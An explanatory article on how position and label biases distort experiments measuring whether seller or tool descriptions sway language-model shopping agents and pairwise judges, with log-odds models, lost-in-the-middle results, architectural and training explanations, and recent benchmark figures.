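# How the order of items distorts measurements of whether third-party content sways language models

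## Measuring influence when no choice is correct

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, increasingly buy products, pick software tools, rank search results and judge which of two answers is better on people's behalf. They base these choices on text about each option, often written by someone who stands to gain from the choice, so researchers test how far such text sways them. But models also favour items by their position in a list, regardless of the items' text. In these tests, that preference can look like an effect of the text, hide a real effect or change the size of the measured effect.

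Suppose that in one trial, a user asks an agent (a model that can act as well as answer) to buy a good desk lamp and gives no other requirements. The agent sees a page of eight lamps with similar prices and ratings. One seller has just rewritten its lamp's description, and the agent buys that lamp. We cannot tell from this one purchase whether the new description made the difference, because the agent might have bought the lamp anyway, or bought it because it came first on the page.

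The description is an example of third-party content, which is text the model reads that comes from neither its user nor its developer. Tool descriptions and web pages are other examples. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses "third party" in much the same sense for an attack in which an outsider plants malicious instructions in what a model reads. Ordinary seller text describes a product and contains no instructions, but it can still change which product the model chooses. The lamp with the new description is the treated item, meaning the option whose text the experimenter has changed, and its slot is its place on the page.

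### Susceptibility as a contrast

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) points out that shopping has no single right product. An experimenter therefore can't count the agent's mistakes, as they could with arithmetic questions, but can count how often it picks each item. Suppose the agent buys the lamp with the rewritten listing in 36 of 200 trials. The lamp's choice share, the fraction of trials in which the agent picks it, is then 18%. That figure alone doesn't show whether the rewriting had any effect, because the agent may have picked the lamp just as often before.

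The experimenter therefore needs a second arm, or condition, in which the lamp keeps its original description. If the agent buys the lamp in 24 of 200 trials there, or 12%, the rewriting has added 6 percentage points, provided that nothing else differed between the arms. Susceptibility is this difference, the amount by which a given piece of third-party content changes a model's choices. In trials of this kind by Allouah and colleagues, the average gain was between 2.7 and 5.6 points, depending on the model.

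"Because of" here refers to a causal effect, which Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024) define in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* as the difference between two potential outcomes. In this case, the outcomes are the choice with the new text and the choice without it. Nobody can observe both in a human shopper, who remembers the first visit. An experimenter can come much closer with a language model by starting a fresh conversation and presenting the same page with one sentence changed.

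Other studies make similar comparisons. *Advertising to Agents*, by Wang (2026), offers a model two software tools and reports how often it chooses one of them when that tool's description includes praise, minus how often it does so when the description is plain. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports how much the chance of choosing a product changes from a baseline. In *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), an agent states its opinion, reads persuasive or control material, and states its opinion again after eight unrelated exchanges.

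The measured influence depends on the baseline. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave GPT-4o pairs of products that matched on price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to one product in each pair. GPT-4o chose that product in every trial when the sentence claimed it was a best-seller, and in nearly every trial when the sentence only mentioned a printed serial number. An experiment that compares a best-seller claim with no added sentence therefore measures the effect of the claim together with the effect of extra text.

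A content effect is the change in a model's choices caused by an item's text when its slot is held fixed, and a position effect is the change caused by its slot when its text is held fixed. Wang measured both in the same two small OpenAI models. Stacked praise raised a tool's share by about 43 points. When the two listings were identical, the first one's share was about 72 points higher than the second's. In that experiment, a comparison of texts that didn't control for order could therefore have an error larger than the content effect.

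### Log-odds

Effects measured in percentage points are easy to read but awkward to add. If a good position alone raises an item's share from 50% to 80%, and a good description alone does the same, the two together cannot raise it to 110%. Statisticians avoid this problem by using another scale.

If the model picks an item with chance p, the odds are p divided by 1 − p. A chance of 80% gives odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4, or four picks for every time the model passes over the item. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 1.4. It is 0 for an even chance and negative for anything less likely. Influences can be added on this scale because it has no upper or lower limit. In the example, the slot contributes 1.4 and the description another 1.4. The total of 2.8 corresponds to odds of 16, or a chance of 94%.

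The logistic function turns log-odds back into a chance:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here e is the constant 2.718…, the base of natural logarithms.

| Log-odds x | Odds | Chance s(x) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0.14 | 12% |
| −1 | 0.37 | 27% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |

The same step in log-odds changes an option's share by different amounts depending on where it starts. Going from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 2 to 3 adds only 7. The same push therefore shows up most clearly in a near-tie, where the options' merits barely differ, and almost disappears when one option was going to win anyway.

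If a model picks the treated item in every trial, the estimated log-odds is infinite, and we cannot tell from the data how strong the text's effect was. In six of the conditions that Buecheler and colleagues tested on GPT-4o, the model chose the favoured product in at least 95% of trials, so the conditions looked alike. The researchers told them apart by raising the product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The premium needed ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

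### A model for two options

With two options, three quantities are enough for a simple model. Let q be the merit of the treated item relative to its rival, as the language model sees it, when both have their original text. Let t be the content effect of the new text, which is zero in the arm with the original text. Let b be the model's preference for the first slot. The log-odds of picking the treated item are then

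- q + t + b when it is in the first slot
- q + t − b when it is in the second slot

The minus sign reflects that the rival is now in the first slot and gets the benefit. A negative b means the model prefers the second slot. In Wang's exploratory trials, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time, which corresponds to a b of about −1.3.

If two products are equally good and the text is unchanged, then q = 0 and t = 0. With b = 1, the model chooses the treated item in s(1) = 73% of trials when it comes first and s(−1) = 27% when it comes second. This 46-point gap is entirely due to position. Averaged over both orders, the share is exactly 50%, the same as for a model with no slot preference.

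The model comes from the statistics of paired comparisons, where it also describes home advantage in sport. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), a software guide, fits it to baseball results and finds that playing at home multiplies a team's odds of winning by 1.35. In the notation above, b is about 0.30, so the home side wins 57.5% of games between equal teams. Researchers have recently applied the model to language models that judge pairs of answers. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, give each judge its own b, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, convert b into the gap between the first and second slots for equally good answers. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a model with such a term over plain average win rates, and notes that standard logistic regression software can fit it.

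Some papers write the same model in a different form. Buecheler and colleagues add a term only when the treated product comes first, so the coefficient on that term is 2b and their constant is q + t − b at equal prices. For lists of more than two items, researchers use a related model, the conditional logit.

This analysis assumes that b is the same for every pair, and real models can break that assumption badly. In Wang's data, the smaller of the two OpenAI models favoured the first slot by 72 points when the listings were identical. The same model favoured the second slot by 71 points when praise was attached to a tool whose stated numeric limit was too small for the job. In the two-option model, a difference in merit can shrink the gap between slots but never reverse it. The two-option model is therefore best used to distinguish the influences, with b as a summary for a particular set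 of choices.

### What the slot can do to a comparison

Suppose the rewritten lamp has one rival, and the lamp is listed second in the original arm but first in the arm with the new text. Even if the text has no effect, with q = 0 and b = 1 the lamp's share rises from 27% to 73%, and the experimenter credits the description with a 46-point increase that position caused. Position is a confounder here, a factor that differs between the arms alongside the content and also affects the choice. The same problem occurs in real markets. Sellers who pay for an advertisement typically get both a "Sponsored" label and a better place on the page, so a raw comparison of sponsored and ordinary products mixes the two effects. Allouah and colleagues assigned labels and places at random and found that the label on its own slightly lowers a product's chances of being chosen.

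The slot can also be a moderator, meaning that the size of the content effect depends on it. If the agent reads the first description in full and only skims the second, the new text might add 1 to the log-odds in the first slot and nothing in the second. Using the two slots equally often in both arms makes the comparison between them fair, but the average effect would still not match the effect in either slot.

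In other settings the text itself changes the slot. A shop's search engine may order the page partly by what the listings say, so a seller who adds the phrase "reading lamp" could move from fifth place to first and win the sale because of the new position. The rewriting would still have caused the purchase, but through the slot, which is then a mediator: the content changes the slot, and the slot changes the choice. Schuler and colleagues call the part of an effect that runs through a mediator the indirect effect, and the rest the direct effect. An experimenter who holds slots fixed measures only the direct effect. That is the right quantity for testing whether the words sway the model, but it leaves out what the seller gained by moving up the page.

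The confounded experiment and the search-engine case can produce identical data, with the treated item higher up and selling better, but they differ in why the item moved. Schuler and colleagues stress that statistical analysis generally cannot determine which role a variable plays, so researchers have to decide beforehand from what they know of the setting. In their example, social support can be a moderator that weakens the link between depression and suicidal thoughts, and it can also be a mediator through which a community programme reduces loneliness.

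A language model usually draws its words partly by chance, so the same page can lead to different purchases. More trials reduce this random noise. With 200 trials in each arm, the 46-point difference above has a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way, and with 20,000 per arm the margin falls below 1 point. But the estimate stays near 46 even though the text had no effect, because repetition does not remove a confounder. It also does not make a moderated effect the same in every slot or separate an indirect effect from a direct one.

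Repeating trials does not remove every kind of chance variation. Buecheler and colleagues collected 113,472 trials, but on only six pairs of products in each of two categories. They caution that these trials measure precisely how a model treats those pairs but provide much less evidence about how it treats other products.

### What an answer key adds

When a test has known answers, order effects can be measured as lost accuracy. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took a large set of four-option exam questions and put the correct answer in slot A for every question, then in slot B, and so on. A model that ignored order would score the same each time. With five worked examples in the prompt, moving the answer from A to B lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, by 56.9 points, while GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by at most 2.2 points between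 slots.

With an answer key, researchers can also check whether a model uses the content at all. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) applies the same rotation to 400 legal questions, showing the models only the answer options. A model that ignored what the options said would be right as often as it picked the slot holding the correct answer. If it picked the four slots 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, its accuracies with the correct answer in each slot would be those same percentages, which add up to 100%. A total clearly above 100% means that the wording of the options helps the model identify the correct answer.

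Preference tests have no correct answer, so influence can't be measured as a drop in accuracy. Buecheler and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B picked the first option in about 97% of trials. In a test that uses both orders equally, such a model picks the treated item near 50% of the time, as would a model that compared two equal products and had no preference. Swapping the order of a pair and checking the individual picks reveals the position bias, but not which product, if either, the model would favour on the text alone.

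One remedy is to give a shopping test a right answer, for instance by making one of several identical products cheaper. This catches some failures, but a good score is only weak evidence that position won't sway the model when options are nearly tied. Li and colleagues conclude, from questions with a correct answer, that models which reason at length before answering are nearly immune to position bias. Suppose a model has b = 1 and the right option has a large advantage, q = 5. It picks that option 99.8% of the time in the first slot and 98.2% in the second, a gap that few tests would detect. With q = 0, the same b produces the 46-point gap. In Wang's results, the smaller model's preference for the first slot likewise vanished whenever one tool plainly did not cover the place or language requested, and was strongest when the listings were identical.

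## Kinds of position effect and what causes them

The number b in the two-option model measures how strongly an agent favours a slot, but not why. An agent that keeps buying the first of eight lamps on a page may have failed to use the text about the later ones, or it may have read about all eight and still favoured the first. It may also favour the number 1 if the page numbers its lamps, or the top left corner if it works from a picture of the page. These position effects distort an experiment on seller text in different ways, and swapping two items and counting the picks does not distinguish between them.

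### Text the model fails to use

An access failure occurs when a model uses a piece of text at one place in its input but not at another. The best-known kind is "lost in the middle", in which models miss facts near the middle of a long input more often than facts near either end. The name comes from *Lost in the Middle* by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), who gave models of that year a factual question and 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, one of which contained the answer. They varied that passage's position in the list and recorded how often each model answered correctly. With 20 passages, the accuracies were as follows.

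| Place of the passage with the answer | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell 22 points from the first position to the tenth, then rose 9 points by the last, forming a U-shaped curve. Claude-1.3's curve had a similar shape but was only about 4 points deep.

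The other passages came in order of relevance, as search results do, so a model might have learned to favor the top of such a list. To check this, the researchers shuffled those passages and told the models that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the answer came at the very start and rose slightly elsewhere, but the U-shaped pattern remained. When they replaced the other passages with random ones, which are much easier to rule out, all the models scored higher, but their accuracy still depended on where the answer was. Newer models often do better, although *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) reports a dip of 7% to 10% in the middle for GPT-5.5 when it works from written notes about a user.

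This experiment measured access to a fact rather than preference between options, because each question had a right answer and the model was not choosing among the passages.

The direct test for an access failure is to ask for something that only the text in that slot can supply, such as the fifth lamp's battery life, and then repeat the question with the lamp elsewhere. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) also checked whether a second copy of the text helped. They placed a school maths problem among other material in an input of about 8,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models read). MiMo-v2-Flash, a model from Xiaomi, solved 98% of the problems at the end of the input but only 22% in the middle. Two copies in the middle raised this to 70%, while one in the middle and one at the end brought it back to 98%. The extra copy at the end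 had the same effect in all nine models tested, to within 4 points, so the models could solve the problems and failed because of where they were placed.

The wrong answers in that study were often answers to other problems. Among the first five models tested, 76% of errors on problems placed in the middle matched the answer to a problem in the surrounding material, compared with 22% at the end. A shopping agent that made the same mistake might attribute one seller's claim to another seller's lamp. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model that can find a lamp's battery life when asked may still ignore it when choosing which lamp to buy.

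Access failures and slot preferences affect a manipulation test differently. An access failure shrinks the measured effect, because text cannot sway a model that does not use it. Suppose two lamps are equally attractive, and a new description of one adds 1 to the log-odds that the model picks it. If the model always uses the description, that lamp's share of picks rises from 50% to 73%. If the description is instead in the middle of a long page, and the model uses it in only one trial out of five and otherwise judges the lamp by its name and price, the share rises only to about 55%, a measured effect of about 0.2 in log-odds.

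Suppose instead that the model reads everything but strongly prefers the rival's slot, by 2 in log-odds. The new description raises the lamp's share from 12% to 27%, so the lamp still loses most trials. But its log-odds rise from −2 to −1, which is the full effect of the text. An analyst working in log-odds can therefore measure the description's influence even when the slot's effect is larger. If the model sometimes skips the text, the analyst would also need to know how often.

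### Slots and labels

A slot preference is a tendency to pick the option in a given place, such as the first or last, when the model has read all the options and their content is held fixed. A label preference is a tendency to pick a particular label, such as "A", wherever it appears. In an ordinary multiple-choice question the two can't be told apart, because A always comes first.

In an example from *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), Phi-3-mini, a small model, was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off and correctly answered A, "heat". The researchers then rotated the options so that A stood for "electrical", "solar" and "light" in turn, and the model still answered A each time. It may have favoured either the first position or the letter A. *PageRecall* (2026) describes the same problem with the last option, in a system that chose D for 22 of 50 questions. The developers asked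 each question again with the option texts moved between the letters, and took a majority vote. This can offset the combined preference for the letter and the position, but it cannot show which was responsible, because D was still last.

To separate them, an experimenter has to permute labels and slots independently. Let b be the pull of the first slot, as before, and let a be the pull of the label "A" when the alternative is "B". For two equally good options, the log-odds of picking the first one are

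- b + a when the first option is labelled "A"
- b − a when the first option is labelled "B"

Half the sum of the two log-odds is b, the effect of the slot, and half their difference is a, the effect of the letter. If a model picks the first option 73% of the time with the usual labels and 27% with the labels reversed, then b = 0 and a = 1, so its choice depends on the letter. If it picks the first option 73% of the time in both formats, its choice depends on the slot. If the rate drops from 73% to 50% when the labels are reversed, the letter and the slot each contribute 0.5. When the options are not equally good, running both formats in both item orders cancels the difference in quality.

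In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to separate label preference from position preference in 20 models. They calculated how often each model was right when the correct answer was A, when it was B, and so on, then measured unevenness as the standard deviation of these accuracies. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on a large set of exam questions, it was 5.5 percentage points. If the letters caused the unevenness, it should persist when they were shuffled and shrink when they were removed. It was 5.1 after shuffling and 1.0 after removal, so the researchers concluded that label preference was a primary cause.

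That conclusion has been challenged. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) repeated the shuffling and found that its effect varied too widely between models to settle the matter. Removing the letters also changes how a model answers, so some of the improvement could have come from the new way of answering. GPT-3.5-Turbo had to write out the whole option, and for the open models the researchers compared the probabilities of the option texts.

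*Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) deals with this by adding a condition that keeps the letters but scores the option texts. Its models, which read images as well as text, remained sensitive to order even without letters. Zheng and colleagues had also found that a pronounced bias remained in some models after the letters were removed. In two sizes of Llama 2, removing the letters made the unevenness slightly worse on two of three question sets, which suggests that b and a in the notation above had opposite signs, so that slot and label preferences had partly cancelled each other out.

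Replacing the labels with other symbols is a weaker test. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* replaced Latin letters with Cyrillic ones and with numbers, and the accuracy of the three models tested moved by at most 2.7 points. This makes a specific preference for Latin letters unlikely. But the symbols stayed in their usual sequence, so the test can't distinguish a preference for the fourth symbol from a preference for the fourth slot.

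Giving every option the same label, such as a dash, leaves no label to prefer. *ABCD* (2026) tests this and cautions that a symbol like "X" may carry its own meaning, since people use it to mark wrong answers. Removing labels can also strengthen a slot preference. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) had models write multiple-choice questions and found that they put the correct answer first more often when the options had no letters. This result may not carry over to choosing products, but it shows that a test without labels may not be a neutral version of a test with them.

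Averaging over item order may not remove position bias if other features of the prompt also affect it. According to a review in *GYROval* (2026), Brucks and Toubia varied five features of a prompt, two ways each, and GPT-4 picked the option in one position up to 91.67% of the time. They removed the bias only by averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt.

### Regions of a page

Agents that work from an image of a web page may prefer a region, such as the top row or the left-hand column, regardless of an item's rank in the list. For example, the fifth of eight lamps starts the second row when the page shows two rows of four, but sits just below the middle when the page shows a single column.

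Experimenters can distinguish a preference for a region of the screen from a preference for a rank by changing the layout while keeping the order fixed. If the agent favours the fifth lamp only when it stands at the left edge, the preference is for a region. If it favours the fifth lamp in every layout, rank is the better explanation. For an agent that also reads the page's code, the experimenter can keep the code in one order and change only where each item appears on screen. Allouah and colleagues have measured regional preferences in ACES, their simulated shop.

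### How the architecture favours both ends

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that represent each token as a list of numbers, or vector, and update these vectors in a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector. A causal mask restricts this mixing so that each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The model predicts the next word from the last token's final vector.

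Information from the first token can therefore reach the last token by more routes than information from later tokens. It goes there directly, and also through every token in between, each of which passes it on in the next layer.

If each token in a three-token input draws equally on itself and the tokens before it, the last token's vector contains a third of each token after one layer. The middle token's vector is by then half made of the first token, so averaging again in the second layer gives the first token more weight. The imbalance grows with more layers.

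Residual connections have the opposite effect. They add each token's old vector to the new mixture, so some of the last token's own information passes directly to higher layers. If each layer keeps half of the old vector and takes the other half from the average, two layers are enough to produce a U-shaped curve.

| Contribution to the last vector | First token | Middle token | Last token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
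| One layer, mask only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers, mask only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Three layers, mask only | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| Two layers, half kept by residual connections | 32% | 24% | 44% |

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, extends this calculation to long inputs. Let x be a token's place as a fraction of the input, from near 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and let H be the number of layers. With the mask alone, the token's influence on the prediction is proportional to

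(ln(1/x))^(H − 1) / (H − 1)!

For two layers, this is 4.6 at a point 1% of the way through, 0.7 halfway and 0.01 at 99%. Residual connections add a separate spike at the very last token. To check the theory, Chowdhury took a 24-layer network with the design of Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, and gave it random weights instead of trained ones. Ranking the input tokens by how much a slight change to each affected the output gave almost exactly the order the theory predicts, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The U was therefore present before any training. It remained in the trained model, where the ratio of the highest influence to the lowest had grown from about 100 to about 1,000.

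Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, apply similar reasoning to trained models. They add a third factor, the positional encoding, which is the part of a transformer that represents how far apart tokens are. Many encodings give more weight to recent tokens, which increases the influence of the end of the input. Chowdhury found that the usual encoding made practically no difference in an untrained network. The two results are compatible because the encoding has nothing to act on when the weights are random.

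Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the predicted influence differed from the measured influence by 0.09 on average (0 is a perfect match). Predictions from a theory without residual connections, in which almost all influence ends up at the first token, were off by 0.62. The researchers also strengthened or weakened the attention step inside six models, and influence shifted towards the start or the end as predicted in all 24 comparisons. This is better evidence of a cause than a close match between predicted and measured influence. But they measured the balance between attention and residual connections in trained models, so part of what they call structural may result from training, an objection Chowdhury makes to an earlier version of their work.

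Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, tested whether the pattern depends on the text. They slid a ten-word window along passages, so that the same words occupied every position, and measured the contribution of each position at each layer in four models. Scrambling the words barely changed these contributions (correlations were above 0.99). The most recent words mattered more in each successive layer, while the advantage of the earliest words faded. We would expect this from counting routes through the network, because a vector in a late layer has few layers left in which to spread its information.

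These results concern influence, and a model can be sensitive to a token without choosing the product it describes. Chowdhury does not claim that the measure tracks retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to future work. The U-shaped curve in an untrained network also poorly explains a preference for the last item on a list, because the spike at the end covers only the last token, which in a typical prompt belongs to the closing instruction, not the last product. Chowdhury found that training spreads the spike over roughly the last 10% to 15% of the input.

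### Training as a rival explanation

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*, argue that the U is an adaptation to the tasks models are trained on. They trained small transformers from scratch on lists of 64 items. Models that had to repeat the whole list in any order tended to begin with the first items. Training others to repeat only the last one to seven items made them better at recalling the end. When GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, their accuracy formed a U. A Llama model with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) recalled nearly everything, but it began its answers from both ends of the list.

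The same paper also contains evidence that architecture matters. On the whole-list task, T5, whose encoder lets tokens attend to those on either side, was about equally likely to start from any part of the list. An older type of network that reads only from left to right favoured the beginning. In the transformers, the researchers disrupted layers with an attention sink, meaning layers that direct most of their attention to the first token. The preference for early items disappeared, while recall of the last few items barely changed. So the advantage for early items required both a left-to-right design and a task that rewarded remembering the whole list, whereas the advantage for late items depended on what the task rewarded.

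Training can also remove much of the U-shaped pattern without changing the architecture. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) gave the open model Mistral-7B extra training on questions whose answers depended on short segments placed anywhere in a long text. The resulting model lost far less information from the middle.

An experiment could decide between the accounts by varying either architecture or training while holding the other fixed. If architecture causes the bias, changing the mask or the strength of the residual connections should move it even when the training data stay the same, and models with the same design should keep similar preferences after different training. If training causes it, copies of one untrained network should come to favour different positions when trained on different data. Finding a U-shaped bias at the start of training would not settle the question,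 because later training may override it, nor would finding one in a trained model.

### Similar designs, different preferences

A purely architectural account is weakest at explaining the choices models actually make. In a larger options-only test in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, which covered about 8,000 legal questions, Llama 3.1 8B picked A 92% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from the same family, picked it 8% of the time. Both are transformers with a causal mask and residual connections. Other models favoured the middle of the list, which is the opposite of a U: Pixtral Large picked B for 46% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro for 59%. The letters were in their usual order, so these figures combine slot and label preferences, but architectural theories predict neither the split between the Llama models nor the preference for the middle.

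Defenders of the theory can reply that architecture sets only a starting point, which Chowdhury says training may overcome. That is reasonable, but the theory then no longer predicts which slot a given trained model will favour.

The cleanest comparisons keep the model's design fixed and vary its training. Liu, Lin and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 before and after the extra training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. The gap between the best and worst positions for the answer was 20 points before and about 10 after. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on questions with either two options or ten, then tested them all on questions with ten. In both families, the models trained on two options strongly favoured A and B, while those trained on ten spread their answers almost evenly.

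*Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two descendants of Llama 2 7B and describes one as moderately and the other as severely biased towards recent text. This is weaker evidence, because the two models differ in both their instruction training and how their developers extended the length of text they can read. In addition, an automated research system produced most of the paper.

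Training data do not fully explain position effects either. Zheng and colleagues compared different sizes of Llama that had learned from the same data and found no consistent preference among them. Liu, Lin and colleagues similarly found that, with long inputs, the smallest Llama 2 favoured only the end, while the two larger ones favoured both the beginning and the end. *HELMET* (2024), which used inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally did best with text near the end, although some Llama 3 models still favoured the beginning. Size, input length and later training all seem to interact with the architecture. An experimenter therefore cannot infer a model's b from its architecture or from a related model, and has to measure it again when the developer releases a new version.

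## How large position effects are in current models

Position effects in recent studies range from almost none to large enough to decide nearly all of a model's choices. In one study from October 2026, swapping two answers changed at most 6 in 100 more verdicts than expected by chance, among that year's models. In another from the same month, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, changed its verdict on about nine in ten pairs of summaries when their order was swapped. Much of the evidence that the problem has gone away comes from questions with a right answer, where a preference for one position is least likely to show.

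### Questions with a right answer

Li and colleagues tested eight models, ranging from 1.7 billion parameters to 1.6 trillion (DeepSeek-V4), on questions from MMLU, a set of about 14,000 four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. For each model, they recorded the largest difference in accuracy between any two positions of the correct answer. Models answered either directly or after reasoning step by step, with or without five worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

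| Model | Direct | Direct, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

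Without worked examples, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt narrowed the gap in six of the eight models. It made no difference to GPT-5.2 and widened the gap slightly in DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers also conclude that larger models are less biased, but the table supports this mainly for the smallest model. When answering directly, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4 had larger gaps than Qwen3-8B.

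The prompt can create part of the effect. Adding five worked examples to it widened the gap from 1.6 to 10.1 points in DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 8.6 to 19.8 in Qwen3-30B. Each letter from A to D stayed with its slot, so all these figures combine slot and label preferences.

The gaps were often much larger in other languages. Li and colleagues repeated the step-by-step test without examples on smaller samples in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. GPT-5.2's gap rose from 3.6 points in English to 20.8 in Chinese. Qwen3-32B's rose from 2.9 to 29.5 in Arabic, and Qwen3-30B's from 3.4 to 27.5 in Japanese. Only DeepSeek-V4's gap stayed below 4 points in all five languages. A developer who finds no position effect in English therefore can't assume that the same model will show none in a Chinese-language shop.

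In a second test, the models answered questions from 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. That document came 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th, and there were 500 questions in each of four languages (all but Japanese). The gaps were between 2.1 and 6.8 points in English, and the largest in any language was 9.8 points, for Qwen3-1.7B in Spanish. GPT-5.2's gaps were all below 3 points. Most models still did somewhat better with the document at either end than in the middle.

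These gaps are far smaller than the 22 points that Liu, Lin and colleagues found for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. But Li and colleagues' test was also easier, because they drew the other 19 documents at random instead of from search results.

Gaps of 2 or 3 points may also be noise. Suppose that between any two positions, a model's answer switches between right and wrong on a random 10% of the 500 questions. The best and worst of five positions would then differ by about 2.3 points on average, even if no position had any advantage.

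The finding that "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, are nearly immune to position effects comes from tests of two models from one developer, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. With thinking switched on, V3.2's accuracy became more even across slots in both the exam and the document test. V4's accuracy on the exam questions had little room to become more even, because step-by-step prompting had already made it nearly uniform.

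To see why thinking helped, the researchers examined 65 document questions on which V3.2 did better with thinking than without. In 38% of them, the version without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in another 28% it had missed the most relevant one. They found no clear reason for the rest. Long reasoning therefore often helped by finding evidence that settled the question, but there may be no such evidence when the choice is between two equally good lamps.

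### Judges that compare two texts

A judge model reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. As with choosing between two lamps, which answer is better can be a matter of taste.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the two answers in 439 such pairs, on topics from computer code to role play. They tested two judges from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Because a model may change its verdict even when it sees the same prompt twice, they subtracted those chance changes:

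excess = (share of verdicts that change after a swap) − (share that change after a plain repetition)

For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts when the test was repeated, so if swapping the order changed 15%, the excess would be 6 percentage points. This measure can slightly understate the effect of order, because random variation sometimes reverses a change that the swap caused.

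The excess was 37 and 21 points for the two judges from 2024, but at most 6 points for those from 2026. The researchers count a judge as having a position bias only when the whole margin of error lies above 5 points, and none of the 2026 judges met that criterion.

Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. All eight had position bias, with an excess of up to 24 points, even though the prompt told every judge to ignore the order. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, derive from Qwen3.8-27B, which had no such bias as an ordinary judge. One possible cause is that the typed models, unlike the ordinary judges, did not write a short explanation before each verdict. But they also had different training and received their requests in a different format, and the researchers note that their design cannot separate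 these causes.

The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 comes from *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which had three model judges compare two summaries of the same news article in both orders, using a set of 1,000 pairs. The judges could reply only with a single letter, for the first summary, the second or a tie. A pair is order-decided when the judge picks the same slot in both orders.

| Judge | Pairs whose verdict changed with order | Second slot picked both times | First slot picked both times | b |
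| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 794 | 1 | −4.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 273 | 27 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 68 | 38 | −0.2 |

The last column gives the researchers' estimates, converted to the b of the two-option model. Ignoring ties, a judge with b = −4.7 would pick the second of two equally good summaries 99% of the time, and one with b = −0.2 would do so 55% of the time.

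*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which covers 21 judges, reports quite different results for the same Claude Haiku 4.5. Swapping the two answers changed its verdict only 12% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers. The figure was 16% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one of the two answers is objectively correct.

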